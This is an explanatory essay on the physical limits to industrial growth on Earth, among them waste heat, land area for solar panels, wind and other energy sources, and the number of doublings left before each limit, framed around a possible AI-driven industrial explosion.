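# Physical limits to industrial growth on Earth: waste heat, land, sunlight and materials

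## Energy, sunlight and the arithmetic of doubling

Earth's size, sunlight, minerals and capacity to shed heat limit how much anyone can make on the planet. Natural scientists and economists have long disagreed about how much these limits matter. In *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, Abbot and Malani describe one side as believing that finite resources constrain growth, and the other that better productivity and substitution can relax the constraint.

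The dispute has stayed fairly academic because energy demand has grown slowly. World demand rose sixfold in the past 75 years, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). That is about 2.6 doublings, or one every 29 years. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) puts growth in 2025 at 1.3 percent, a rate that would double demand in 54 years. Even at the faster rate, demand would take more than two centuries to reach a ceiling 300 times present use.

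The question has become relevant because machines may become able to make more machines without human labour. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, starts from the fact that nobody can manufacture workers. A firm that builds a second factory needs people to staff it, and a whole economy has no second workforce. So people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the remainder goes to replacing worn-out equipment. If AI could do the work humans do at a competitive cost (Binder's meaning of AGI, artificial general intelligence) and could run robots too, the economy could manufacture its own workers. Most output could then go back into building capacity, and Binder estimates from US government data that such an economy would double roughly every year. The economists Trammell and Korinek also conclude that fully automating production would raise growth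 dramatically, even if nobody automated research.

Once labour is no longer scarce, natural resources still are, but they limit how far growth can go more than how fast it happens. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder calculated that if mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc took ten times as much equipment as it does now, the economy's maximum growth rate would fall by about 2 percent. The same increase for oil and gas would nearly halve the rate, but an economy can switch to other sources of energy. The speed of growth depends mainly on how quickly the stock of machines can reproduce itself. An economy that doubles every year would reach a resource limit a thousand times its current size in ten years.

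### Power, and where it goes

Power is the rate at which something uses energy, and a watt is one joule of energy per second. A human body runs on about 100 watts. The world economy runs on about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion watts, which is about 2,500 watts for each of 8 billion people. A petawatt (PW) is a thousand terawatts.

The 20 TW is a rounded figure. The IEA counted 655 exajoules of energy supply in 2025, an exajoule being a billion billion joules. Spread over the 31.6 million seconds in a year, that is 20.8 TW. The Energy Institute's total is just above 600 exajoules, or about 19 TW. The two bodies agree closely on fossil fuels, at around 520 exajoules, but differ on the other energy sources.

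Both totals measure renewables differently from other energy sources. *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026) explains that the Energy Institute counts the energy in coal, oil, gas and nuclear fuel as it enters the system, but for renewables it counts the electricity that comes out. The IEA's numbers follow the same pattern. Reactors and solar panels produced nearly equal amounts of electricity in 2025, about 2,860 and 2,700 terawatt-hours. Yet nuclear power appears in the IEA's total as 31 exajoules, while the solar electricity amounts to less than 10.

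This lopsided treatment is correct for an account of heat, because a reactor releases three units of heat for each unit of electricity, and all three warm the surroundings. But the same totals overstate how much solar power would be needed to replace today's fuels, because much of the fuel energy never does anything useful and needs no replacement. The IEA has begun to estimate "useful energy", which *Useful energy demand (IEA)* (van der Leun, 2026) describes as the energy that directly produces a service such as movement, heat or cooling. Roughly a third of the present 20 TW supply is useful in this sense, or about 7 TW.

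The useful third of the energy also becomes heat, though later than the two-thirds that energy analysts often describe as wasted heat. Evans and Nam cite an estimate for world transport in which 105 units of energy go in and 20 units move people or goods. Most of the difference leaves immediately through exhaust pipes and radiators. The 20 units go into pushing air aside, flexing tyres and heating brakes, and become heat within minutes. A computer converts practically all its electricity to heat as it runs. The exceptions are small. Smelting stores some energy in metal, which rusting releases over decades, and some light and radio waves escape to space.

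The Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko wrote in 1969, "All the energy used by man is transformed into heat". Balbi and Lingam (2025) quote him in *Waste Heat and Habitability*. By the laws of thermodynamics, they note, any engine that turns heat into work must discard part of the heat, and in practice present society loses half or more of its energy in conversion. They therefore treat waste heat as roughly equal to energy use. They also find that cutting the heat tenfold would change their results only modestly, for reasons explained by the arithmetic of doubling below.

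### The Earth's energy account

The Earth intercepts about 173,000 TW of sunlight, while humans use 20 TW. According to UCAR, an American consortium for atmospheric research, a square metre directly facing the Sun at the Earth's distance receives about 1,371 watts. The average over the whole globe, day and night, is a quarter of that, or about 340 watts per square metre, because a sphere has four times the area of the disc it presents to the Sun. Multiplying this average by the Earth's surface area of 510 trillion square metres gives the total of about 173,000 TW.

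Clouds, bright ground and the air reflect 29 percent of incoming sunlight back to space, according to NASA, while the atmosphere absorbs 23 percent and the surface 48 percent. Rounding the reflected share to 30 percent leaves about 121,000 TW. Averaged over Earth's surface, that is close to the 240 watts per square metre given in NASA's *Climate and Earth's Energy Budget*.

| Flow | Watts per square metre | Terawatts |
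|---|---|---|
| Sunlight arriving | 340 | 173,000 |
| Sunlight reflected | 100 | 52,000 |
| Sunlight absorbed, and heat radiated away | 240 | 121,000 |
| Heat from radioactivity inside the Earth | 0.07 | 38 |
| World energy use | 0.04 | 20 |

Human energy use is thus about one part in 6,000 of the sunlight that the planet absorbs. It is about half as large as the heat from radioactive decay in the Earth's interior, so one more doubling would make the two about equal. Both have only a tiny effect on the climate. Balbi and Lingam cite an estimate that the greenhouse gases people have added exert a warming effect of 2.7 watts per square metre, which is nearly seventy times the heat from human energy use.

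*The Physics of Sustainability* (Halloy, Chatzimpiros and colleagues, 2025) describes the Earth as closed to materials and open to energy. Thinly spread sunlight comes in and heat goes out, while the stock of matter stays practically fixed. A factory can warm a river and the river can warm the air, but the planet as a whole can cool only by radiating heat, because space is a vacuum.

The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, measured in kelvins from absolute zero, so a body 1 percent hotter radiates about 4 percent more. This keeps the climate stable. If the Earth takes in extra heat, it warms until the extra radiation matches the extra heat. To radiate twice as much, a body needs to be about 19 percent hotter. For the Earth's surface, which averages about 288 kelvins (15°C), that is a rise of about 54 degrees Celsius.

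A bare ball that radiated 240 watts per square metre would have a temperature of 255 kelvins, or −18°C. The ground is 33 degrees warmer because of the greenhouse effect, in which water vapour, carbon dioxide and other gases absorb most of the heat the ground gives off and radiate part of it back down. WeatherSTEM's *Earth’s Energy Budget*, a teaching page, gives the flows as shares of incoming sunlight. The surface takes in 48 percent directly from the Sun and a further 100 percent as heat from the atmosphere. It gives up 5 percent by convection, 25 percent by evaporation and about 117 percent by radiation. The two totals match to within rounding, as they must in a steady climate. NASA's *Surface Energy Budget* explains that the surface, the atmosphere and the atmosphere's outer edge must each give off as much energy as they receive.

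Albedo is the share of incoming light that a surface reflects. Forest and open ocean have an albedo near 0, fresh snow has one near 1, and the Earth averages about 0.3. Small changes in albedo have large effects because the Earth receives so much sunlight. If the planet's albedo fell by 0.01, the Earth would absorb another 1,730 TW, more than eighty times the power people now use.

Balbi and Lingam put all this into one line:

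$$\frac{S}{4}(1-A) + Q = \tau\,\sigma T^4$$

The left side is the heat coming in. *S* is the sunlight on a square metre that faces the Sun, *A* is the albedo, and *Q* is the heat that industry adds. The right side is the heat going out, where *T* is the surface temperature, *σ* is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, and *τ* is how freely the atmosphere lets the ground's heat escape. *τ* is about 0.6 today and would be 1 without a greenhouse effect. The model has no clouds, oceans or seasons, so it can't produce regional forecasts, but it does show three ways industry can change the heat balance. Burning uranium or coal raises *Q*. Carbon dioxide lowers *τ*, and UCAR notes that this is already making the Earth gain heat. Dark solar panels on bright ground lower *A*.

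A solar panel adds little heat, because the ground beneath it would have turned most of the same sunlight into heat anyway. All the energy that industry uses eventually becomes waste heat, but only the added heat, the part that the Earth would not have absorbed without industry, warms the planet.

### Limits of supply, habitability and choice

A supply limit is the most energy or material that anyone can obtain, whatever the side effects. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates the materials needed for a solar power system covering all the world's land. It would deliver about 6 PW, or 300 times present energy use. Nobody proposes to build it, since it would leave no room for farms, forests or towns. The figure is only the supply limit for land-based solar power.

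A habitability limit is the level of activity beyond which the Earth becomes harmful or deadly to people and other life. Balbi and Lingam take the loss of liquid water as the extreme case. Serious harm would start at a much lower level of activity and has no sharp threshold, so setting any single number for the limit requires deciding how much harm is too much.

There is enough coal in the ground to power a much larger economy than today's, but Binder argues that burning it would cause catastrophic climate damage long before it ran out. The limit on a coal-fired economy therefore depends on habitability as well as supply, and an estimate based only on reserves will be much too high.

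A chosen limit is a lower level set by law, treaty or preference. The best-known example is the aim of keeping global warming to 1.5°C. People can exceed a chosen limit and go on much as before, or move it, which they can't do with the other kinds of limit. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that the agency's latest outlook has the world on course for at least 2.4°C this century. In the agency's scenario for returning to 1.5°C by 2100, warming stays above that level for decades and peaks at 1.7°C. A chosen limit may still be the one that stops growth, if it is the lowest and somebody enforces it.

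### Counting in doublings

If energy use is *P* today and doubles *n* times, it becomes *P* × 2ⁿ. Setting that equal to a limit *L* and solving for *n* gives the number of doublings that remain:

$$n = \log_2\!\left(\frac{L}{P}\right)$$

The number of doublings between present use and a limit is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the limit to present use. A limit eight times present use is three doublings away, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The 6,000 TW of the all-land solar system is 300 times present use, or 8.2 doublings away (log₂ 300 ≈ 8.2).

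| Limit (TW) | Multiple of present use | Doublings remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 30 | 4.9 |
| 6,000 | 300 | 8.2 |
| 60,000 | 3,000 | 11.6 |
| 121,000 (all absorbed sunlight) | 6,050 | 12.6 |

The first three limits in the table are a factor of ten apart, and each step changes the answer by 3.3 doublings. A large error in a limit therefore has little effect on the answer, which is why Balbi and Lingam could reduce waste heat tenfold without overturning their conclusions.

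Smaller errors in the inputs have little effect on the number of doublings. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman uses round figures of 10¹³ watts for human energy use and 2 × 10¹⁷ watts for sunlight. Their ratio is 20,000, compared with about 8,700 from the more careful figures above, a difference of 1.2 doublings. Using the IEA's 20.8 TW instead of the Energy Institute's 19 TW changes the result by about an eighth of a doubling. The only uncertainty in the baseline that has much effect is the convention for counting fuels. If solar electricity could do the work of today's fuels with a third of the energy, a solar-powered economy would have up to 1.6 more doublings available than the 20 TW baseline implies.

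Whether a factor of ten matters in practice depends on the speed of growth. A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, or about 96 years at the pace of the past 75 years, so a tenfold error in the limit would change the date when industry reaches it by about a century. If industry doubled every year, the same error would change the date by a little over three years.

Any date given for reaching a limit depends on the assumed doubling time, which forecasters have gotten wrong before. Budyko wrote in 1969 that, at the growth rate of the time, heat from human activity would rival the energy coming from the Sun in less than 200 years. Energy use was lower then than it is now, so his forecast required more than twelve doublings, or at least one about every 16 years. His physics still holds, but growth has slowed since then, so the projected date is now centuries later.

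The formula also counts doublings of energy use. Output can double more often than energy use if the economy produces more from each joule over time. The formula starts from the whole world's energy use, but robots would start from less. A robot sector that used 1 percent of the world's energy would need 6.6 doublings to match what the world uses today.

Exponential growth also leaves much of a limit unused until shortly before reaching it, which people tend to find hard to believe when they are living through it. Half of the limit is still unused when it is one doubling away, and three-quarters is unused when it is two doublings away. With the 6,000 TW ceiling, five doublings would raise energy use from 20 TW to 640 TW, 32 times today's level, and leave nearly nine-tenths of the ceiling unused. Three more would bring it to 5,120 TW, and the next would overshoot. If energy use doubled every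 year, it would go from about a tenth of the ceiling to all of it in little more than three years. For comparison, *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that most factories today take one or two years to build.

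## How much power sunlight and surface area can supply

The 6,000 TW ceiling for solar power on land comes from multiplying four numbers:

$$P = A \times I \times \eta \times r$$

*P* is the electric power, *A* the area in square metres, and *I* the average sunlight on each square metre of ground. The efficiency *η* is the share of sunlight that the panels turn into electricity under test conditions. The performance ratio *r* accounts for losses in real conditions from dust, higher panel temperatures and wiring. Binder assumes 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, an efficiency of 25 percent and a performance ratio of 0.8, so each square metre delivers 200 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 watts. Covering all 149 million square kilometres of the Earth's land with panels would yield about 6,000 TW, which is 8.2 doublings above present energy use.

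The figure of 200 watts per square metre is an average that includes nights, clouds and winters, so it is well below the 1,000 or so that a panel receives when facing the midday sun under a clear sky. If anything, 200 is a little high, since Binder chose it to describe a sunny site. The average over all land, including Antarctica and Greenland, is about 184, and northern Europe gets little more than 100. Using 184 lowers the total to 5.5 PW, a difference of only a tenth of a doubling.

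The 6 PW figure also doesn't include losses after the electricity leaves the panels. Panels produce nothing at night, and the cheap iron-air batteries in Binder's design return only about 55 percent of the energy put into them. If half the output passed through such batteries, between a fifth and a quarter of the total would be lost, or about 0.4 of a doubling. Power lines and converters would lose some more.

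### Gaps between the panels

Binder's panel is a thin plastic film that machines unroll across the ground without gaps, whereas existing solar farms leave more than half of the ground uncovered. Bolinger and Bolinger (2022), in *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV*, outlined 736 American solar farms on satellite images and compared each farm's area with its output. These were more than 90 percent of all the large American solar farms that came into operation by 2019. Panels at a fixed tilt would typically cover 40 to 50 percent of the ground if laid flat. Panels that turn to follow the Sun would cover 25 to 40 percent, because they need wider gaps to avoid shading each other in the morning and evening.

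The median output for 2019 was 447 megawatt-hours per acre a year for fixed panels and 394 for panels that turn to follow the sun, or about 13 and 11 watts per square metre. At 12 watts per square metre, all the world's land would supply 1.8 PW instead of 6 PW, removing 1.7 of the 8.2 doublings. This figure slightly overstates the output of a whole site, because Bolinger and Bolinger measured only the ground the rows of panels occupy. At one large solar farm in Nevada, the rows took up 69 percent of the leased land.

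The figure of 12 watts per square metre reflects prices more than physical limits. Where panels cost more than land, builders space them out so that each one catches as much light as possible, and the light that falls in the gaps is wasted. If land became scarce, builders would close the gaps and accept less power from each panel. The panels in the sample were also less efficient than today's. The 40-watt figure is therefore a better estimate of the supply limit, while the 12-watt figure fairly describes what people build when they don't need to save land.

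### Deserts, seas and the whole planet

The Sahara covers about 9 million square kilometres. At 40 watts per square metre, it would supply 360 TW, which is 18 times present energy use, or 4.2 doublings. It receives about 250 watts of sunlight per square metre, more than Binder's figure of 200, which would raise the total to about 450 TW and add a third of a doubling.

In *Empowering the Earth system by technology*, the physicist Axel Kleidon (2020) puts the world's barren land at 19 million square kilometres. All of it would supply 760 TW, or 5.2 doublings. Some of that land is too steep, is covered by moving dunes, or has owners who would refuse. A quarter of it would supply 3.2 doublings. Meeting present demand would take very little of it. Kleidon calculates that panels of 20 percent efficiency could generate 18 TW from 400,000 square kilometres, which is about the size of Germany and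 2 percent of the barren land. His calculation leaves out losses and the gaps between panels, so a solar farm of today's design would need three or four times as much land.

The ocean offers far more room. It covers 361 million square kilometres and receives about 185 watts of sunlight per square metre on average, nearly the same as land. Panels across all of it would supply about 13 PW, and panels across the entire planet about 19 PW, or 9.9 doublings. Leaving out the polar seas, where ice would crush the floats, would reduce output only slightly because the sun there is weak.

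Waves are a much bigger obstacle. Silalahi and Blakers (2023), in *Global Atlas of Marine Floating Solar PV Potential*, looked for calm water within 300 kilometres of land, using 40 years of hourly reconstructions of wind and waves on a grid of 11-kilometre squares. They judged each square by the worst conditions in that record, since a float has to survive the worst storm. They also marked down the tracks of tropical cyclones. The calmest waters lie near the equator, around Indonesia and in the Gulf of Guinea. Seas where waves rarely exceed 6 metres and winds rarely exceed 15 metres per second could supply about a million terawatt-hours a year from roughly 1 percent of the ocean, which is 114 TW, or 2.5 doublings.

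| Area under panels | Million km² | Watts per m² | Power (TW) | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm seas near land | about 4 | 32 | 114 | 2.5 |
| Sahara | 9 | 40 | 360 | 4.2 |
| All barren land | 19 | 40 | 760 | 5.2 |
| All land, spaced like present solar farms | 149 | 12 | 1,800 | 6.5 |
| All land, no gaps | 149 | 40 | 6,000 | 8.2 |
| All ocean, no gaps | 361 | 37 | 13,400 | 9.4 |
| Whole surface, no gaps | 510 | 38 | 19,400 | 9.9 |

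The figure for calm seas depends heavily on how rough a sea the floats can withstand. ANU in Canberra, the authors' university, gives 225,000 terawatt-hours a year for waters where waves stay below 4 metres. That is only 26 TW, barely more than the world uses now. Builders also have little experience at sea, since less than 0.2 percent of the world's roughly 10 gigawatts of floating solar capacity is in open water, according to *A new wave of floating solar innovators* (Thompson, 2026). Salt corrodes the equipment and marine life grows on it. The ocean rows of the table therefore show how much sunlight is there, but provide little evidence about whether anyone could collect it.

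Solar power on land is also limited because most land already has other uses, dark panels on pale desert make the Earth absorb more heat, and the panels and cables need a lot of metal.

### What limits a solar cell

More efficient solar cells would produce more power from the same land, but physics limits their efficiency. A solar cell is a semiconductor, a material in which an electron needs a minimum amount of energy, called the band gap, before it can move and carry a current. A photon, or packet of light, with less energy than the band gap can't free an electron, and any energy a photon has above the band gap turns to heat almost at once. A smaller band gap therefore lets a cell use more photons but wastes more of the energy in each one. Every cell also loses some energy by emitting light. With the best band gap, a cell with a single absorbing material can convert at most 33.7 percent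 of the energy in sunlight to electricity, a maximum called the Shockley–Queisser limit.

Manufacturers can exceed the limit for a single material by stacking two. The upper layer has a large band gap and absorbs blue and green light. It lets red and infrared light through to a lower layer with a smaller band gap. Two ideal layers could convert about 46 percent of sunlight into electricity. The most advanced commercial design puts a thin film of perovskite (a family of crystals that absorb light very strongly) on top of silicon. Its limit is up to 43 percent, according to pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent* (2026). Each additional layer adds less. An infinite stack would convert nearly 70 percent of ordinary sunlight, and somewhat more if mirrors concentrated the light.

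Laboratory cells have passed the single-layer limit. In July 2026 the Chinese manufacturer LONGi presented a silicon-perovskite tandem cell with an efficiency of 35.5 percent. Efficiency falls as devices grow, because current has further to travel and defects are harder to avoid. PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell* lists 34.3 and 32.2 percent for the company's larger tandem cells and 31.4 and 29.4 percent for its finished modules. LONGi's best silicon-only cell reaches 28.13 percent. Three-layer cells could in theory be more efficient than tandems but are at an earlier stage of development. *Record-Breaking Triple-Junction Solar Cells*, in Optics & Photonics News, reports 30.02 percent, up from 13 percent for the same researchers' first attempt in 2018.

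Binder's 25 percent is lower than these numbers, but it is for a film with two perovskite layers and no silicon. He avoids silicon because it is heavy and takes a lot of energy to make. The laboratory record for two perovskite layers is about 28 percent, and he expects 22 to 25 percent from a finished module. Another light and flexible design, which pairs perovskite with an organic material, reached 28.04 percent in July 2026, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Chinese Scientists Set World Record for Solar Cell Efficiency* (2026).

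More efficient solar cells would not change the number of doublings by much. Going from 25 percent efficiency to that of LONGi's best module would add 0.3 of a doubling, reaching the 43 percent limit would add 0.8, and reaching 70 percent would add 1.5. Even a 100 percent efficient cell, which the laws of thermodynamics rule out, would add only two.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) sets the ceiling for renewable energy at all the sunlight the Earth intercepts, about 173,000 TW, explicitly neglecting conversion losses for the moment. That allows 13.1 doublings of energy use, 3.2 more than panels over the whole surface would give. Of the difference, 0.9 comes from the atmosphere, which stops nearly half the light, 2 from the efficiency of the cells, and 0.3 from dust, heat and wiring. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra and colleagues, 2025)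 calls the total available starlight a "luminosity limit" and argues that no civilization living on starlight could reach it, because some energy always degrades before it can do useful work.

### Plants and wind

Plants use the energy of light before it turns to heat, roughly as solar cells do, but through chemistry. Photosynthesis can be 34 percent efficient in favourable conditions, but *Physical limits of wind energy within the atmosphere* (Kleidon, 2020) gives a median of 0.8 percent for land ecosystems, and the plants use up about half of that. If power stations burned the rest at an optimistic 60 percent efficiency, about 0.2 percent of the sunlight would end up as electricity, roughly a hundredth of what a solar panel delivers.

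In *What limits photosynthesis?* (2020), Kleidon argues that the air around leaves limits photosynthesis more than the leaves themselves do. He reasons that air can bring carbon dioxide to leaves only about as fast as it carries water vapour away, and that the Sun's heating of the ground limits this exchange. Drought on land and scarce nutrients at sea reduce photosynthesis further. All the photosynthesis on Earth stores about 220 TW. Using all of it as fuel would allow 3.5 doublings of human energy use and leave no food for animals.

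Wind starts at a greater disadvantage. Sunlight can do a lot of work because it comes from the Sun, which is very hot. *Working at the limit* (Kleidon, 2023) explains that sunlight loses most of that capacity when the ground absorbs it and turns it into heat at ordinary temperatures. Only temperature differences can then drive the air.

He estimates the result by treating the atmosphere as a heat engine, like a steam turbine, that runs between the tropics and the rest of the world. The tropics absorb 306 watts per square metre and the higher latitudes 177. If no heat moved between them, the tropics would be about 59 degrees hotter in his model. Winds carry heat out of the tropics, and thermodynamics limits how much of that flow can become motion:

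$$G = \frac{J}{2}\cdot\frac{T_h - T_c}{T_h}$$

*G* is the power that goes into the winds, averaged over each square metre of the Earth. *J* is the heat the winds carry away from each square metre of the tropics. It is divided by 2 because the tropics make up half the surface in the model. *T_h* and *T_c* are the temperatures of the warm and cold halves. The more heat the winds carry, the smaller the temperature difference that drives them, so *G* is largest when they have halved that difference, to about 30 degrees. *J* is then about 32 watts per square metre and *T_h* about 305 kelvins, so *G* is 16 × 30/305, or 1.6 watts per square metre.

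Estimates from weather observations range from 2.1 to 2.5 watts per square metre, about 1 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Nycander criticised the theory in *Review of the revised version of “Working at the limit”*, objecting that Kleidon's 2023 article relied on a model with only two boxes. Nycander twice advised the journal to reject the article, but the journal published it. The dispute matters little for the supply limit, because the estimate of about 2 watts per square metre from observations does not depend on the theory.

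Turbines can't capture all of this, because each one slows the air and leaves less energy for the next. Kleidon calculates that total output peaks when turbines absorb two-thirds of the momentum that comes down from the air above, which slows the wind near the ground by 42 percent. The electricity generated then equals about 26 percent of the energy that friction would otherwise have used up. For 2 watts per square metre, that is about 0.5 watts per square metre, or about 255 TW for the whole planet, which is 3.7 doublings.

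Kleidon's more detailed estimates are lower still, at 0.26 watts per square metre on land and 0.30 at sea, and climate simulations support them fairly well. They amount to 39 TW on land, or one doubling, and 108 TW at sea. He considers them somewhat too low because they use wind speeds 10 metres above the ground, while modern turbines stand about 100 metres tall.

A small wind farm in a good spot can produce more than 6 watts per square metre because wind reaches it from the side, across land with no turbines. Once a farm stretches for about 100 kilometres, it has used up most of that supply, and its output is limited by how fast new energy comes down from the air above. Multiplying the output of a small farm by the area of a continent therefore gives a limit about ten times too high. Flying turbines in the jet streams would not help. In climate simulations, they yielded under 0.1 watts per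 square metre and reduced the energy of the whole atmospheric circulation by about a third.

### Water, tides and heat from below

Rivers carry about 40,000 cubic kilometres of water to the sea each year. If all of it fell from the land's average height of about 800 metres and turbines captured all of its energy, they would produce about 10 TW. That is half of present energy use, so hydropower could not support even one doubling of that use.

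The Moon and the Sun put less than 4 TW into the tides. Waves get their energy from the wind, so they are part of the wind total. The assessment *Ocean Energy* puts the wave potential at 3,074 terawatt-hours a year, or about 0.35 TW. The estimate covers only the 20 countries that have surveyed their waters, so the true figure is higher, but it is unlikely to be hundreds of times higher.

The Earth holds a large stock of geothermal energy but releases it slowly. About 45 TW of heat flows out through the surface, roughly half from radioactive decay and the rest left over from the planet's formation. If wells gathered all of it and turned a tenth into electricity, a reasonable share for low-temperature rock, they would deliver about 4.5 TW. Deep drilling can extract stored heat much faster than the interior replaces it, but this depletes the stock and brings up heat that would otherwise have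 stayed underground.

Solar power is thus the only natural flow on Earth that could support more than about four doublings.

### Electricity and fuel

The 6 PW is electricity, whereas most of the 20 TW that people now use is fuel, and a joule of electricity usually does more than a joule of fuel. An electric motor turns about nine-tenths of its electricity into motion, while a car engine turns about a quarter of the energy in petrol into motion. A heat pump can deliver three joules of warmth for each joule of electricity because it moves heat from outdoors instead of making it. If electricity replaced all of today's fuels and the world needed only the roughly 7 TW that is useful now, the same 6 PW would allow 9.7 doublings instead of 8.2.

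Present electricity use of about 3.5 TW is too low a baseline to compare with 6 PW, because it leaves out all the vehicles, boilers and furnaces that still burn fuel. Using it would give almost 11 doublings, which overstates the room for growth.

A robot economy might not gain the full 1.5 doublings from electrification either. Much of the saving comes from cars and home heating, and an economy focused on growth would spend a larger share of its energy on mining and smelting. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that chemistry allows, and making hydrogen or synthetic fuel from electricity loses energy. The number of doublings available to heavy industry is probably closer to 8.2 than to 9.7.

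People's own needs, by contrast, would use little of the total. Silalahi and Blakers suppose that ten billion affluent people each use 20 megawatt-hours of electricity a year once nearly everything runs on it. That is 23 TW, which would require panels covering 0.7 million square kilometres, about half a percent of Earth's land.

### Sources that need no sunlit ground

Nuclear fission, nuclear fusion and sunlight collected in space avoid the area limit because they do not depend on how much light falls on each square metre of the Earth, but they have other supply limits.

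Uranium is scarce on this scale. Nachtrieb and Smith count 10.7 million tonnes of it, which would release about 5,600 exajoules in present-day reactors. They put world energy use at 633 exajoules a year, so the uranium would last nine years if it replaced every other source. An economy running at 6 PW would use it up in 11 days. Breeder reactors get some sixty times more energy from each tonne because they can also use the common form of uranium, which ordinary reactors mostly leave behind. With breeders, the same uranium would last the 6 PW economy almost two years. After that, the economy would have to filter uranium from seawater, which contains several hundred times as much.

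Fusion has far more fuel. Each cubic metre of seawater contains about 33 grams of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the deuterium in all the oceans holds 15.8 trillion exajoules, enough to supply 6 PW for more than 80 million years. Their figure assumes reactors that fuse deuterium alone. This is harder than fusing it with tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen and the usual choice for experiments. Binder leaves fusion out of his growth estimates because he considers it too speculative.

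Satellites could collect sunlight that would have missed the Earth and send the power down as microwaves or laser light. The receivers would still need land, but the beam would reach them day and night and through most weather, so they could deliver more per square metre than the 40 watts of a solar panel. Like power from a reactor, power from orbit would end up as added heat on Earth.

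## Waste heat from nuclear, fossil and space-based energy

Nuclear reactors and power satellites avoid the limit on land, but all the energy they supply becomes added heat, as does the energy in coal, oil and gas. *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models* (2009) sorts energy sources by whether they add heat. Wind and hydropower add none, because friction would have turned the same energy into heat anyway. Solar panels add some if they reflect less sunlight than the ground they cover, and geothermal wells add some because they bring heat to the surface faster than rock conducts it.

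The heat released per joule of electricity also varies by source. A reactor releases about three joules, and a fusion plant that drove a steam turbine would release about as much. A solar power satellite leaves the losses of its panels in space, so only the beam it sends down adds heat to the Earth. If the receiver turned 80 percent of the beam into electricity, each joule of electricity would bring 1.25 joules of heat. For the same warming, satellites could then supply 2.4 times as much electricity as reactors, or 1.3 more doublings. Balbi and Lingam also mention orbiting mirrors that would shine extra sunlight onto ordinary solar farms. With panels of 25 percent efficiency, these would bring nearly four joules of heat per joule of electricity, more than reactors do.

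Fossil fuels warm the Earth far more through the carbon dioxide they emit than through their waste heat. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that human activity exerted a warming effect of 3.10 watts per square metre in 2025, compared with 0.04 for waste heat. Carbon dioxide alone accounted for 2.37. Carbon dioxide also stays in the air for centuries, so its effect accumulates, while a power station stops adding heat when it closes. Waste heat therefore matters mainly for an economy that has given up fossil fuels or captures their carbon.

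### From Budyko to boiling oceans

People first noticed waste heat in cities. Li, Varquez and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems*, trace the subject to Luke Howard, who wrote in 1833 that he was surprised London's fires, factories and inhabitants did not warm the city more. In 1878 a writer named Eaton calculated from London's coal consumption that the city released about 12 watts per square metre, enough to warm its air by 1.2 degrees an hour. Over a whole day, that would have made London about 30 degrees hotter than the countryside if the heat had not escaped to the surroundings.

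Budyko applied the idea to the whole planet in his 1969 forecast, described earlier. By the early 1970s Warren Washington was testing the effects of waste heat in some of the first global climate models. In 1975 the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner reasoned that any technological species, anywhere in the universe, will eventually overheat its planet if its energy use keeps growing exponentially.

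The best-known version of the argument is by the physicist Tom Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022). He assumed that energy use keeps growing by 2.3 percent a year, which is close to the historical rate and conveniently multiplies it by ten every century. He then calculated the Earth's temperature after *t* years:

$$T = \left(\frac{S(1-A) + p_0\,e^{rt}}{4\sigma}\right)^{1/4} + 33$$

*S*, *A* and *σ* mean the same as in the Earth's energy balance, with *S* = 1,360 watts per square metre and *A* = 0.293, and *r* is the growth rate. The starting value *p₀* is human energy use in 2000 divided by the area of the disc that the Earth presents to the Sun, or about 0.1 watts per square metre. The fraction gives the temperature the Earth would have without a greenhouse effect, and the 33 degrees are today's greenhouse effect.

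The temperature reaches 373 kelvins, the boiling point of water, when industry releases about 264,000 TW. That is 13,200 times present energy use, or 13.7 doublings. Energy use growing at 2.3 percent a year would reach that level in just over 400 years.

Murphy doesn't expect the oceans to boil. He thinks energy use will more likely peak within decades, and he calculates the boiling date to show that growth can't continue at its historical rate for long. His figure is much too high as an estimate of how much industry the Earth can take, since people would die long before the oceans boiled. It also leaves out the ways a warming climate traps more heat.

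### How much warming a watt causes

Balbi and Lingam derive the warming from the energy balance given earlier, in which absorbed sunlight plus industrial heat *Q* equals the heat radiated away, *τσT*⁴. Without industry, *Q* is zero and the temperature is *T₀*, or 288 kelvins. Dividing the equation with industry by the one without it cancels both *τ* and *σ*, and leaves

$$\Delta T = T_0\left[\left(1+\frac{4Q}{(1-A)S}\right)^{1/4}-1\right] \approx \frac{T_0\,Q}{(1-A)S}$$

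The approximation on the right holds while *Q* is small compared with sunlight. With an albedo of 0.3, it gives 288/952, or 0.30 degrees for each watt per square metre.

Percentages give the same result. One watt per square metre is 0.42 percent of the 238 that the Earth absorbs. Because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, the temperature needs to rise by only a quarter of that percentage, which is about 0.1 percent of 288 kelvins, or 0.3 degrees.

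The strength of the greenhouse effect cancels out of this formula only if it stays the same, but warming strengthens it. Air can hold about 7 percent more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, for each degree of warming. Melting snow and ice uncover darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight. Changes in clouds probably add to the warming on balance. These effects, called feedbacks, would lower *τ* and *A* in the equation as the temperature rises. Balbi and Lingam hold both constant, and accept that their formula probably underestimates the warming.

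Without feedbacks, the Earth would radiate an extra 3.3 watts per square metre for each degree it warms. Feedbacks cancel about 2 of those watts, leaving 1.25, so the planet has to warm by 0.8 degrees to get rid of each added watt per square metre.

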